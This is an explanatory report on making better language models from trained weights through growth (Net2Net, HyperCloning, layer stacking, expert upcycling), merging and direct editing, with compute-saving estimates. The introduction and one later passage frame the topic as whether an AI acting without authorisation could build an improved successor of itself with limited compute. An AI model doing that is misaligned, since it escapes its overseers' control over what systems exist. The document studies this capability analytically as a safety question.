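# Improving a neural network by growing, merging or editing its existing weights instead of retraining it

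## What it means to reuse trained weights, and what retraining costs

A neural network's weights are the numbers inside it that determine what it computes. Engineers can change a trained network's weights in three main ways without training a new network from scratch. They can enlarge the network and train it further (growth), compute one network's weights from those of several trained networks (merging), or set weights directly to new values (editing). People mostly use these methods to save money. The methods also raise the question of whether an AI without the computing power for a large training run could still make a better version of itself from existing weights. An AI acting without authorisation would probably be in that position, with only a handful of machines compared with a leading laboratory's data centres.

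### How a network works and how training changes it

A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic steps, and its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have billions of weights. According to an MIT News article on teaching these models new information, the weights contain the model's knowledge. They are stored in large tables called matrices, which are grouped into layers that the model applies one after another.

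A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's hidden state. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains that each layer adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the hidden state is a running total carried through the whole network. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model with 0.8 billion weights, the hidden state has 1,024 entries. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. A forward pass is one such run on an input, with the weights unchanged. To write an answer, the model repeats the forward pass for each new token.

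Training starts from random weights. The model predicts the next token in a piece of text, and a number called the loss measures how far off the prediction was. A backward pass then works from the loss back through the layers to calculate the gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss. A program called the optimizer moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats with more text. Editing the weights directly is hard because nobody chooses them individually during training or has a list of what each one does afterward.

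Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text from a very large and broad collection. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss at this stage measures how well the raw model compresses the information in text. Reinforcement learning follows and teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Fine-tuning is a looser term for further gradient training of a pretrained model, usually on a much smaller set of chosen examples. It is the most familiar kind of warm start, a training run that begins from trained weights instead of random ones. Once developers deploy the model, its weights normally stay fixed. A user can change the prompt, but that change lasts only for the task.

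### What training costs

The usual unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication. For a dense model, one that uses all its weights on every token, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token, and training takes about 6. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives both figures by counting operations. In a forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass adds 4 more because it needs two matrix products of the same size. One gives the gradients of the layer's own weights, and the other gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, which is needed to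 compute the gradients of earlier layers.

The research group Epoch AI estimates training compute with the same rule, multiplying the result by the number of times a run goes through its data. The rule is approximate. According to the group's analysis, the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass when the model processes text in large batches, but can take three times as much when the batches are small.

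Training a model with 7 billion weights on 300 billion tokens takes 6 × 7 billion × 300 billion, or about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Dividing this by the speed of the hardware, as EleutherAI does in its guide to the arithmetic, gives the training time. A single AI chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need a year. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens would take 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about three hours on that chip. "Retraining" can refer to either, so a method that needs far less compute than pretraining may not need less than fine-tuning.

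Leading laboratories use far more compute than this example. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4 that most of the Claude models the company released this year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That ceiling is about 8,000 times the compute used to train the 7-billion-weight model. The pseudonymous forum user backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that it covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and a reply there points out that the largest models could exceed it, since McCandlish said only "most". McCandlish also said that many recent gains came from better algorithms and not just from more compute. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability can therefore fall.

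The simple rule needs adjusting in two cases. In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, so the amount of arithmetic depends on the weights that the token uses, which may be a small share of the total. For very long texts, the rule leaves out a lot of arithmetic, because it ignores the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. How To Scale Your Model estimates that this work dominates only when the text has more than eight times as many tokens as the hidden state has entries, or about 64,000 tokens for a hidden state with about 8,000 entries.

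Memory also limits training. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. In the textbook's example, keeping all of them takes about 84 terabytes for a 64-layer model that processes 4 million tokens per step. Engineers reduce this by storing only some of the results and recomputing the rest, or by using smaller batches. Training still has to hold gradients and the optimizer's records, so a machine that can run a model may not have enough memory to train it.

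### What growth, merging and editing take and give

Growth takes a trained network and produces a larger one, with more layers, wider layers or more experts. The larger network then normally needs a great deal of further training. *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training* (Wang, Panda and colleagues, 2023) used only about 100 training steps to learn how to map a small model's weights onto a large one, then trained the large model as usual. Some enlargements are function-preserving, meaning that the larger network at first gives exactly the same outputs as the smaller one. It has more room to learn but has not yet learned anything new. Each training token also takes more compute. Doubling the 7-billion-weight model and training the result on another 100 billion tokens would take 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, two-thirds of the compute used in the original run.

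Merging combines several trained networks, called donor models, into one, in the simplest case by averaging their weights. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define merging as combining networks' weights without additional training, and note that the merged model takes no more compute to run than any one donor. Averaging two models with 7 billion weights each takes one addition and one multiplication per weight, about as much work as running one of them on a single token.

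The expense of merging lies in training the donor models, which usually have to be fine-tuned from the same base. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so swapping two of them along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks trained from separate random starts will therefore arrange similar features in different places, and a plain average mixes unrelated weights. Song and Zheng write that this typically ruins performance, even when both networks were good. Models fine-tuned from the same base keep its arrangement, so their weights still correspond. Someone who wants to merge in a new skill therefore needs to find a suitable donor or fine-tune one.

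Editing changes some of a single network's weights without changing its size. It requires no training run, but someone has to work out which weights to change and check that the change helped. For example, in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics by reasoning about Qwen's weights and writing code to alter them. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Later the same month, another group reported a model that edited its own weights.

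Checking an edit can easily take more arithmetic than making it. Testing an edited 7-billion-weight model on 500 problems, with eight answers to each and up to 16,384 tokens per answer, can take up to 65 million tokens and roughly 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is only about 1/14,000 of the compute used in the pretraining run, but a search that tests dozens of edits this thoroughly would take more compute than the three-hour fine-tuning run. Testing on fewer problems takes less compute but raises the risk of mistaking a lucky score for an improvement.

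### What to ask of a reported gain

Papers in this field report results as percentages that are hard to compare, so it helps to ask the same three questions about each result. How much compute did the method save, and whose compute does that figure include? Did the method give the model a new ability, or remove an obstacle to using one it already had? Does the gain hold on other tasks, and can others reproduce it?

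How much compute reuse saves often depends on whether the count includes training the original model. Wang and colleagues started from trained models half the size and reported compute savings of 44.7% for BERT-Base and 22.5% for GPT2-Medium, two older language models, compared with training them from scratch. If the half-size model had been trained on as many tokens as the large one, then by the rule above it would have needed half the compute of training the large model from scratch. Adding that to the 55.3% that remained for BERT-Base gives about 105%, slightly more than starting over. Someone who can download the small model for free can reasonably leave out the compute used to train it, but not someone who has to train it first.

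Editing raises the same issue, because the frontier model that chooses the edits also uses compute. Barry reports that Astra took about eight hours and 28 forward passes of the small model to choose which weights to change and by how much. Maier notes in *Weight-Space Programming* (2026) that the experiment didn't compare the edits with remedies that need less compute, such as changing the settings for how the model picks its next token. Goedecke argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026) that ordinary training is still the best way to update a model, and likens direct edits to patching a compiled program when one could change the source code.

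The same experiment shows why a higher score may not mean a new ability. Before the edit, 93% of Qwen's answers on MATH-500 hit the limit of 32,768 tokens because the model got stuck repeating itself. The edit cut this to 33%. Maier concludes that the edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability, and reports that the researchers agree. They also tried Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, and Astra raised its score only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. This is fairly strong evidence, though from just two models. Removing an obstacle is still useful, but it only lets a model use skills it learned in earlier training, and each obstacle can be removed only once.

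Growth is different in this respect, because the larger model can learn things in later training that the smaller one had not learned. Merging falls in between. A merged model may do things that no single donor could, but its skills come largely from the donors' earlier training.

Researchers check whether a gain carries over by testing on held-out problems, which nobody used while making the change, and on unrelated tasks. Astra's edit raised the small model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 21.0% to 62.3%, although Astra's task was to improve mathematics. It is much less certain that the gains are repeatable, because the researchers ran Astra only once at each budget of forward passes, and nobody knows how much a second run at the same budget would differ. More passes did not always help. The 48.1% on MATH-500 came from the run with a budget of 50, while the run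 with 25 reached only 14.1% and scored lower on IFEval than the run with 10.

For an AI trying to build a successor, repeating a gain also means improving the model further with another round. Testing whether that is possible takes several rounds of editing or merging, each starting from the model the last one produced and evaluated on new held-out problems.

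## Enlarging a trained network without losing what it has learned

When a trained network is enlarged, the new weights need starting values. Random values would add noise to a computation that already works, and part of the next training run would go to undoing the damage. Growth methods therefore calculate the new weights from the old ones. Some are function-preserving, meaning that the enlarged network initially produces the same outputs as the original, while others let the outputs change and rely on further training to repair them.

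### Copying a neuron

Each neuron in a layer multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds the results and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The next layer multiplies the neuron's output by its outgoing weights. Widening a layer means adding neurons to it.

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, introduced a way to do this without changing what the network computes. Their method copies an existing neuron with its incoming weights, then divides the outgoing weight between the copies. Suppose a neuron has an outgoing weight of 6 and, on some input, an output of 2. It contributes 6 × 2 = 12 to the next layer. After copying, two identical neurons each have an output of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, so together they contribute 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 12. Both have the same incoming weights, so their outputs match on every input and the total never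 changes. In practice the method picks many neurons at random and may copy one of them several times, so the general rule is:

new outgoing weight = old outgoing weight ÷ number of copies, counting the original

The three Google researchers tested this on Inception, an image-recognition network. They trained a narrow version with about 30% of the usual weights in most layers, then widened it to the standard size. The widened network reached the same final accuracy as a standard network trained from random weights, but sooner. Widening the narrow network by adding neurons with random weights was slower.

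Exact copies of a neuron stay identical when training resumes, so the network can't compute anything new with the extra neuron. The gradient for a neuron's incoming weights depends on its inputs and its outgoing weights, which are the same for both copies, so the optimizer changes both by the same amount at every step. Chen and colleagues recommend adding a little noise to the weights of every copy except the first, which makes the larger network only approximately equal to the smaller one. The noise is unnecessary if training includes dropout, which switches off neurons at random, because the copies then receive different gradients.

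Splitting the outgoing weight unevenly also gives the two neurons different gradients, and it keeps the network's outputs exactly the same. Weights of 4 and 2 still add up to 6, but a change in the first neuron now affects the next layer twice as much as an equal change in the second.

### Widening a language model

In a language model, all layers share one hidden state, so the whole of it has to grow at once. Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Smart*, developed a method for this at Apple called HyperCloning. In its simplest form, the new hidden state is two copies of the old one, end to end. If W is a weight matrix in the small model and x is its input, the large model gets a matrix made of four blocks, each equal to W/2. Each half of the output is then

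(W/2)x + (W/2)x = Wx

which is what the small model computed. At the end of the network, the method doubles only the input of the last matrix, so the large model produces a single set of next-token probabilities, the same as before.

Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The attention block contains several heads. Each head scores how much one token should draw on another by multiplying two vectors entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing the sum by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. If enlarging the network duplicates every entry, the sum doubles but the divisor grows only by a factor of √2, so the score is √2 times too large. HyperCloning corrects this by dividing one of the vectors by √2. Engineers can also keep the heads at their original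 size and duplicate them, which needs no correction.

Language models also rescale the hidden state before each block, in many cases using its mean and variance. Copying the existing entries changes neither. For example, (1, 3) and (1, 3, 1, 3) both have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. An older and simpler method fills the new entries with zeros, but (1, 3, 0, 0) has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.5, which changes the rescaled values. Zhang (2021), in *Transfer Training from Smaller Language Model*, used zeros and considered the effect very small, but when Zhang enlarged a BERT model from 108 million to 355 million weights, its score on one test of factual knowledge fell from 14.8 to 7.2, and on another from 15.9 to 10.3. Zhang attributes the loss to the rescaling and expects further training to correct it quickly.

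HyperCloning splits the weights evenly by default, but its copies still diverged during training. Samragh and colleagues compared the two halves of several weight matrices and found that their similarity fell from 1, meaning identical, in most layers. They think dropout is a likely reason but did not establish this. Adding an uneven split made little difference. The arrangement of the copies mattered more. Placing W in two diagonal blocks with zeros elsewhere also preserves the function exactly, but of the four versions they tried, this one improved the least on random weights. Two enlarged networks can therefore have the same outputs and still differ in how well they train.

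Preserving the function doesn't prevent forgetting, either. The cloned models tended to lose accuracy early in further training, most visibly the one grown from OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights. They recovered with more training, and Samragh and colleagues leave the cause of the drop unexplained. A run that stops too early could therefore leave the large model worse than the small one.

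### Adding a layer that changes nothing

Net2Net can also make a network deeper by inserting a layer that initially passes its input on unchanged. The new layer's weights start as the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its neurons still apply their activation function, so this works only if applying that function a second time changes nothing. That is true of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, because none remain after the first time, but not of the logistic function, which squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1.

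Language models make this easier because their hidden state is a running total. Engineers call this a residual connection. If h is the hidden state and F is what the block computes, then

new h = h + F(h)

A block whose output is zero leaves h unchanged, so every later layer receives the same input as before. Setting the block's last set of weights to zero is enough to make its output zero, whatever values its other weights have.

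Such a block can still learn. Suppose one of its neurons has an output of 5 and an outgoing weight of 0. The neuron contributes nothing yet, but raising the weight to 0.1 would add 0.5 to the hidden state. The loss therefore depends on this weight, and the optimizer can use the gradient to adjust it. Once the outgoing weights are nonzero, the rest of the block receives gradients too.

The new layers can differ in type from the old ones. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *MIDUS*, inserted layers with a memory in place of the feed-forward block. The memory is a table of stored vectors from which each attention head retrieves a few. These vectors start at zero, so the enlarged model at first matches the original. The attention weights come from the pretrained layer that follows. After further training, Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights performed better with these layers than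 with inserted copies of whole layers, and the memory layers added fewer weights.

### Copying trained layers

Most methods for adding depth copy trained layers, which changes the function the network computes. If a layer adds 1 to some entry of the hidden state, a copy placed right after it will add roughly another 1, so the layers above receive a different input than before.

Adding a layer to a current model usually does little damage. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Sunk Costs* that these models rescale the input to each block and then add the block's output to the hidden state. One extra addition changes the hidden state only a little. The original Transformer and BERT rescaled the hidden state after every addition, so an extra layer disturbed them more.

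Engineers can arrange the copies in two ways. Stacking repeats the whole sequence, so layers 1-2-3 become 1-2-3-1-2-3. Interposition duplicates each layer in place, which gives 1-1-2-2-3-3. Both have a rationale that predates large language models, as Wang, Panda and colleagues recount in their 2023 paper on learned growth. Stacking came from the observation that upper layers in BERT function similarly to lower ones. Interposition treats the layers as successive steps along a path, so doubling them makes the steps finer.

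Wang, Ding and colleagues prefer interposition for well-trained models because weight size follows a pattern across layers. In the trained mixture-of-experts models they examined, the weights are small in the first layers, grow through the middle and shrink slightly near the end. Stacking breaks this pattern because it puts a copy of the first layer directly after the last. In their 20-layer model, the typical weight size rose from 0.0323 in the first layer to 0.0356 in the last, then dropped back to 0.0323 where the second copy began. This drop was about ten times the average difference between neighbouring layers. After 16,000 more training steps it had shrunk from 0.0033 to 0.0006, so part of that training went into repairing the break.

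To compare the two arrangements, they doubled the depth of a model with 3 billion weights, of which each token uses 700 million. Interposition led to a lower loss and higher accuracy, but only if the small model had already trained for long enough. The results began to diverge at about the amount of compute recommended under the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per weight. Counting only the 700 million weights each token uses, that is 14 billion tokens, which take 6 × 700 million × 14 billion, or about 5.9 × 10¹⁹, FLOP. Interposition was also better when they quadrupled the small model's depth, and when they used a model with 17 billion weights trained with 13 times its recommended compute.

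The rising pattern of weight sizes became stable at about the point when interposition began to outperform stacking. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since much else changes as a model trains. Rescaling the stacked copies to remove the drop would be a more direct test. The practical advice is better supported. Developers usually train small models well past the Chinchilla amount, so someone who doubles the layers of a published model should probably duplicate each layer in place.

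### Learning how to enlarge

All these copying rules rest on a guess about which starting weights will train well. LiGO, the method of Wang, Panda and colleagues, replaces the guess with a short training run. It calculates every weight in the large network as a weighted sum of weights in the small one:

large network's weights = M × small network's weights

Here M is a matrix, and training determines the numbers in it. Learning all of M would be impossible, because even with only one square matrix per layer, growing from 6 layers of width 512 to 12 layers of width 768 would require about 11 trillion numbers. LiGO therefore separates width from depth. For width, each new row of a weight matrix is a mixture of the old rows, and each new column is a mixture of the old columns. For depth, each new layer is a mixture of all the widened old layers, which takes one number for each pairing of a new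 layer with an old one, or 12 × 6 = 72 in this example. The whole map then needs fewer than 5 million numbers.

Stacking, interposition and Net2Net's copying are all special cases of this map. To stack a 6-layer network, for instance, LiGO would make new layer 7 from 100% of old layer 1 and 0% of the others.

LiGO learns M with about 100 steps of gradient training while the small network's weights stay fixed. This training aims to lower the loss, not to keep the outputs unchanged, so LiGO is not function-preserving. After those steps, an enlarged image model still classified 72% of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and normal training raised this to 81.7%. Learning M for longer hardly helped. With 1,000 steps, the enlarged BERT model needed as much training afterward as it did with 100. With 10,000 steps it needed slightly less, but the saving was smaller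 than the extra compute spent on M.

Some of LiGO's benefit appears before any further pretraining. Wang, Panda and colleagues used it to enlarge BERT-Small to the size of BERT-Base, and after fine-tuning alone, the enlarged model did better on a set of language tasks than BERT-Small with the same fine-tuning. However, even 100 steps of LiGO require gradients through the large network, so the machine needs enough memory to train that network, while copying needs only enough to hold the weights.

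### Turning one block into several experts

Engineers can also grow a dense model into a mixture of experts, a process called upcycling. They copy a layer's feed-forward block several times, and each copy becomes an expert. They add a router, a small set of weights that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then sums the chosen experts' outputs, weighted by the router.

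At first the experts are identical, so it doesn't matter which ones the router chooses. If it gives two experts weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and both compute y, the result is 0.7y + 0.3y = y, as in the dense model. This holds as long as the router's weights add up to 1. Upcycling increases the number of parameters much more than the amount of arithmetic, but the machine running the model has to store all the experts.

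Like copied neurons, the experts must become different from one another for the extra weights to be useful. The new router starts with random weights, so it has not learned which tokens belong together. According to Wang, Ding and colleagues, upcycling therefore needs a lot of noise, 50% or more, to make the experts diverge.

A model that is already a mixture of experts needs far less noise, because its router is already trained. Wang, Ding and colleagues doubled the experts in each layer from 64 to 128 and the number that each token uses from 4 to 8, and copied the router's weights along with the experts. An expert and its copy then get the same score, so the top eight are the previous top four and their copies. Adding noise equal to 1% of the weights' normal spread raised accuracy by about 1% compared with exact copies, while too much noise seemed to do harm. New experts with random weights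 did much worse, so the gain came from what the copies had inherited and not only from the differences between them. Doubling the experts without letting each token use more of them also worked less well.

Adding experts disturbed the model less than adding layers, but adding layers usually led to higher accuracy after further training. This may be partly because the deeper model used more weights for each token, 997 million compared with 892 million. Even so, unchanged outputs at the start are a poor guide to which enlarged model will end up better. Wang, Ding and colleagues also added both layers and experts, one after the other, and the order made no difference to the final accuracy.

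### What happens inside depth-grown models

Copying layers seems to change how a model works as well as how quickly it trains. The evidence is from three papers by one group of researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Google. Their models grew during pretraining, in most cases starting with four layers and gaining four at a time, so the findings may not apply to deepening a finished model.

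In ordinary language models, later layers often contribute little to the final prediction, a problem some researchers call the curse of depth. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) tested whether growing a model's depth helps. They used an existing method, MIDAS, which repeatedly copies the middle block of four layers, and their own variant, LIDAS, which copies the four layers around the exact middle. In a model with eight layers, MIDAS copies layers 1 to 4 and LIDAS copies layers 3 to 6.

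They trained small adapters that turn the hidden state at each layer into a prediction, which shows how far the model has got by that layer. On a task that requires tracking variables, an ordinary 24-layer model reached its final accuracy by layer 18. The grown models kept improving up to the last layer, so they make better use of their later layers.

The table below compares models with 1.7 billion weights, all trained on the same data. The reasoning primitives are simple artificial tasks, such as copying words or working out the value of a variable after several assignments. LN-Scaling, which other researchers designed to make later layers more useful, changes how a model rescales its hidden state but does not grow the model.

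| Model | Loss on new text (lower is better) | Factual questions | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 18.6 | 13.8 | 34.8 |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 18.5 | 16.1 | 40.9 |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 19.1 | 18.6 | 47.3 |
| LN-Scaling | 1.97 | 18.6 | 11.0 | 44.4 |

The grown models predict text no better than the ordinary one and score about the same on factual knowledge, but they do better on the reasoning tasks and took less compute to train. Their use of later layers may not explain the better reasoning, because the LN-Scaling model gained almost ten points on the reasoning primitives while relying on its later layers even less than the ordinary model did. The gains also vary with model size, and at 360 million weights MIDAS scored slightly below the ordinary model on the primitives.

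The copied layers still reflect their origin, with each position in a group of four having its own role. In the MIDAS model, for example, the third layer of each middle group draws directly on the output of almost all earlier layers. Whole groups are partly interchangeable. When Kapl and colleagues swapped blocks of eight middle layers, the ordinary model's performance dropped to chance, but the grown models stayed above it. Reversing the order of four neighbouring layers hurt the grown models more than swapping blocks did.

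This resembles looping, where a model runs the same layers several times in a single forward pass. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, found similar signs in models trained to loop, including heavier use of later layers and a pattern that repeats with each loop. However, looped layers share one set of weights, while copied layers start with the same weights and can then diverge.

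Those separate weights appear useful. A model that ran four layers six times scored 33.8 on the reasoning primitives, close to the ordinary 24-layer model's 34.6. But it scored only 15.1 on factual questions, compared with the ordinary model's 18.6, probably because it has fewer weights to store facts. Growth seems to provide some of the benefit of repetition without that loss. Repeating a middle block at run time can also improve grown models that weren't trained for it, but it rarely helps ordinary models. Grown models also learned faster from fine-tuning. On one difficult variable-tracking task, 64 examples lifted the LIDAS model above chance, while the ordinary model was still close to chance after 128.

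Growth can also multiply particular parts of a network. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) traced the origins of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what came after it. If a text has already mentioned Marie Curie, an induction head helps the model predict "Curie" after the next "Marie". In a LIDAS model with 3 billion weights, the twelve strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original four-layer network. Ten of them came from two heads that were already strong before the first copying step. When the researchers disabled induction heads, the grown model lost more of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt than the ordinary model did.

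This makes the grown model better at using its context and, in some cases, worse without it. With eight worked examples in the prompt, it scored about 7 percentage points higher than the ordinary model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But it was worse at predicting the beginning of a document, and matched the ordinary model only after about 1,000 tokens. Kapl and colleagues also ran a small image-labelling experiment in which a model could either read the answer from its context or memorise it in its weights. A model that grew from 4 to 12 layers was better at using the context than a model trained with 12 layers from the start, but worse at memorising. On both measures it performed much like the four-layer model it had grown from, so an enlarged network may keep the small one's weaknesses as well as its skills.

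## How much training compute growth saves

Copying trained weights into a larger network is useful only if that network then needs less training. To measure this, researchers also train a network of the same size from random weights and compare how much compute the two runs need to reach the same loss:

saving = 1 − (compute of the grown run ÷ compute of the run from scratch)

If the grown run takes 60 units of compute to reach a given loss and the run from scratch takes 100, the saving is 40%. A negative saving means growth used more compute than training from scratch. The result depends heavily on which loss researchers choose for the comparison and whether they count the compute used to train the small model.

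### Speedup and saving

Some papers report a speedup instead, which is always a larger number. Du, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Stacking Your Transformers*, define it as

speedup = (compute of the run from scratch ÷ compute of the grown run) − 1

In their largest experiment, they trained a model with a quarter of the intended layers on 10 billion tokens, stacked four copies of it to make a model with 7 billion weights, and kept training. The stacked model needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that an ordinary 7-billion-weight model reached with 300 billion, a saving of about 35% (1 − 194 ÷ 300). The paper's abstract reports the same result as a 54.6% speedup (300 ÷ 194 − 1), which is easy to misread as saving more than half the compute.

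The 194 billion tokens already include the small model's training. Because that model was a quarter of the size, its 10 billion tokens took as much compute as 2.5 billion tokens for the large one. Leaving out that training would raise the saving by less than one percentage point.

Du and colleagues trained the small model on anywhere from zero to 50 billion tokens before stacking it. Stacking an untrained model was no better than starting from scratch, but 1 billion tokens of training already gave a clear speedup. For a model like Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, the small model should be trained on about 42 billion by their fitted rule. That would take roughly 0.5% of the compute of the full run. Growth here is a short first stage of a planned training run rather than a way to reuse a finished model.

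### Counting the small model's training

The saving can be measured on new compute, which excludes the small model's training, or on total compute, which includes it. The choice matters much more when the small model has had a lot of training.

LiGO reduced training compute by 44.7% for BERT-Base (about 110 million weights) and by 22.5% for GPT2-Medium (345 million). These figures appear to exclude the compute used to train the small models, because Wang, Panda and colleagues don't mention it.

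Treating BERT-Small as half the size of BERT-Base, as the paper does, gives a total of about 105% of the compute for a run from scratch, but this is probably too high. The number of weights in a Transformer's layers is proportional to depth times width squared. BERT-Small has 6 layers of width 512 and BERT-Base has 12 of width 768, so BERT-Small is 22% as large by this measure. If both models trained on the same number of tokens, the total would be about 55% + 22% = 77%, a saving of 23%. The same calculation for GPT2-Medium gives 77.5% + 28% = 105.5%, slightly more than a run from scratch.

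Counting the compute used to train the small model can change which small model is the better starting point. LiGO saved 45.2% of new compute when it grew BERT-Large from BERT-Base and 30.3% from BERT-Small. But BERT-Base takes much more compute to train. On the same assumptions as before, the savings on total compute would be about 17% from BERT-Base and 24% from BERT-Small. BERT-Small is therefore the better starting point unless a trained BERT-Base is already available.

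Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, give an even starker example, based on earlier work by Komatsuzaki and colleagues. Engineers train a dense model on 2 trillion tokens, turn it into a mixture of experts and train that on 0.4 trillion more. A fresh mixture of experts would need 2.4 trillion tokens to match it. Upcycling has saved 83% of the new tokens and none of the total. (It would still save some total compute, because a token usually takes less arithmetic in the dense model.)

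### Why the saving shrinks in longer runs

Small models learn more per unit of compute at first, but large ones eventually reach a lower loss. In *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models*, Shen, Walsh and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a small GPT-2 model until its progress slowed, enlarged it without changing its outputs, and continued training. The table shows how much compute they saved by doubling a model's depth to reach GPT2-Large, which has 768 million weights in their version.

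| Length of the comparison run from scratch | Saving |
|---|---|
| 5,000 steps | 37.0% |
| 10,000 steps | 11.0% |
| 14,000 steps | 6.1% |

They estimate that stopping at roughly 10,000 steps is most efficient, so the 37% saving applies to a model trained for too few steps. Enlarging the model twice, doubling its depth each time, saved somewhat more in the longer runs, including 10.4% at 14,000 steps.

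Growth mostly saves compute at the start of a run, when a small model can learn the same things as a large one with less compute. As the run gets longer, this head start becomes a smaller share of the total. Du and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a model with 410 million weights on 750 billion tokens, nearly 100 times the amount the Chinchilla rule recommends. Their speedup was 53.1% at 400 billion tokens and 31.0% at 700 billion, or savings of 35% and 24%. The head start itself grew only from about 139 billion tokens to 166 billion. They fitted a curve to the difference in loss and expect some benefit to remain after 8 trillion tokens, but that is more than ten times as long as the run they observed.

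Another reason for caution about these figures is that they compare unfinished models. Toward the end of training, developers normally lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, and this lowers the loss. Du and colleagues had to stop their runs before the schedule finished because other jobs took priority on their machines. The advantage remained after fine-tuning in one test. A stacked model with 3 billion weights, trained on 290 billion tokens, averaged 57.3% on a set of language tasks after fine-tuning, compared with 55.8% for an ordinary model trained on 400 billion tokens.

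Widening models has saved compute less reliably than deepening them. When Du and colleagues enlarged models from 400 million to 1.1 billion weights, stacking gave a speedup of 49.1%, and adding layers that initially had no effect gave 46.6%. None of the four widening methods beat training from scratch, and three were clearly slower. One of the four was their own version of LiGO, although Wang, Panda and colleagues had reported a saving of 41.6% from widening BERT without adding layers. The two groups counted compute differently and used different kinds of model, but the disagreement is a good reason not to assume that savings on BERT carry over to current language models.

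A lower loss doesn't guarantee equal performance on every task either. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, a model grown in both width and depth reached the loss of the 5,000-step run with 28.8% less compute, but it needed 95% more compute to match that run on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. By 14,000 steps the two methods were about equal on this test. Shen and colleagues suspect that training is unstable just after the enlargement. They also found that training became very unstable when they enlarged the weights but reset the optimizer's records to zero. This could be a problem for anyone who grows a downloaded model, since developers often publish the weights without those records.

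### Larger models and newer results

Wang, Ding and colleagues tested growth on models that had already trained for a long time. They took 12 checkpoints of a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion weights, doubled the depth of each to reach 6 billion, and trained every enlarged model with another 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A model with 6 billion weights trained from scratch with the same 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP reached an average accuracy of 38.8%. The model grown from the earliest checkpoint reached 42.1%, and the one grown from the second-latest reached 49.0%.

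Most of that last advantage existed before the extra training began. Right after it was enlarged, the model scored 46.4%, well above the fresh model's final score. The comparison shows that a well-trained model is worth keeping, which is useful but unsurprising. When the researchers gave every model the same total compute, growth roughly matched or slightly beat training from scratch. It did worse only when they enlarged the model so late that little compute remained. They recommend using at least about as much compute after the enlargement as before it.

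Their largest run grew a model from 17 billion weights to 70 billion in two steps. They trained it on about 600 billion tokens, doubled its layers and trained on 300 billion more, then doubled its experts and trained on a final 100 billion. The result scored 64.2% on average, 6.2 points above a model trained from scratch with the same additional compute. It also scored 3 points above the original 17-billion-weight model trained to the same total compute. Neither comparison measures the saving in total compute, which would require training a 70-billion-weight model from scratch with the full budget.

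Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They deepened a model partway through a single training run by repeating a middle block and giving each added repeat its own copy of the block's weights. Unlike most earlier researchers, they tuned the training recipe separately for each design and chose the best balance of model size and data for each compute budget. The grown model needed 35% less total compute than a standard one at 10²⁰ FLOP (a factor of 1.55) and 44% less at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP (a factor of 1.8).

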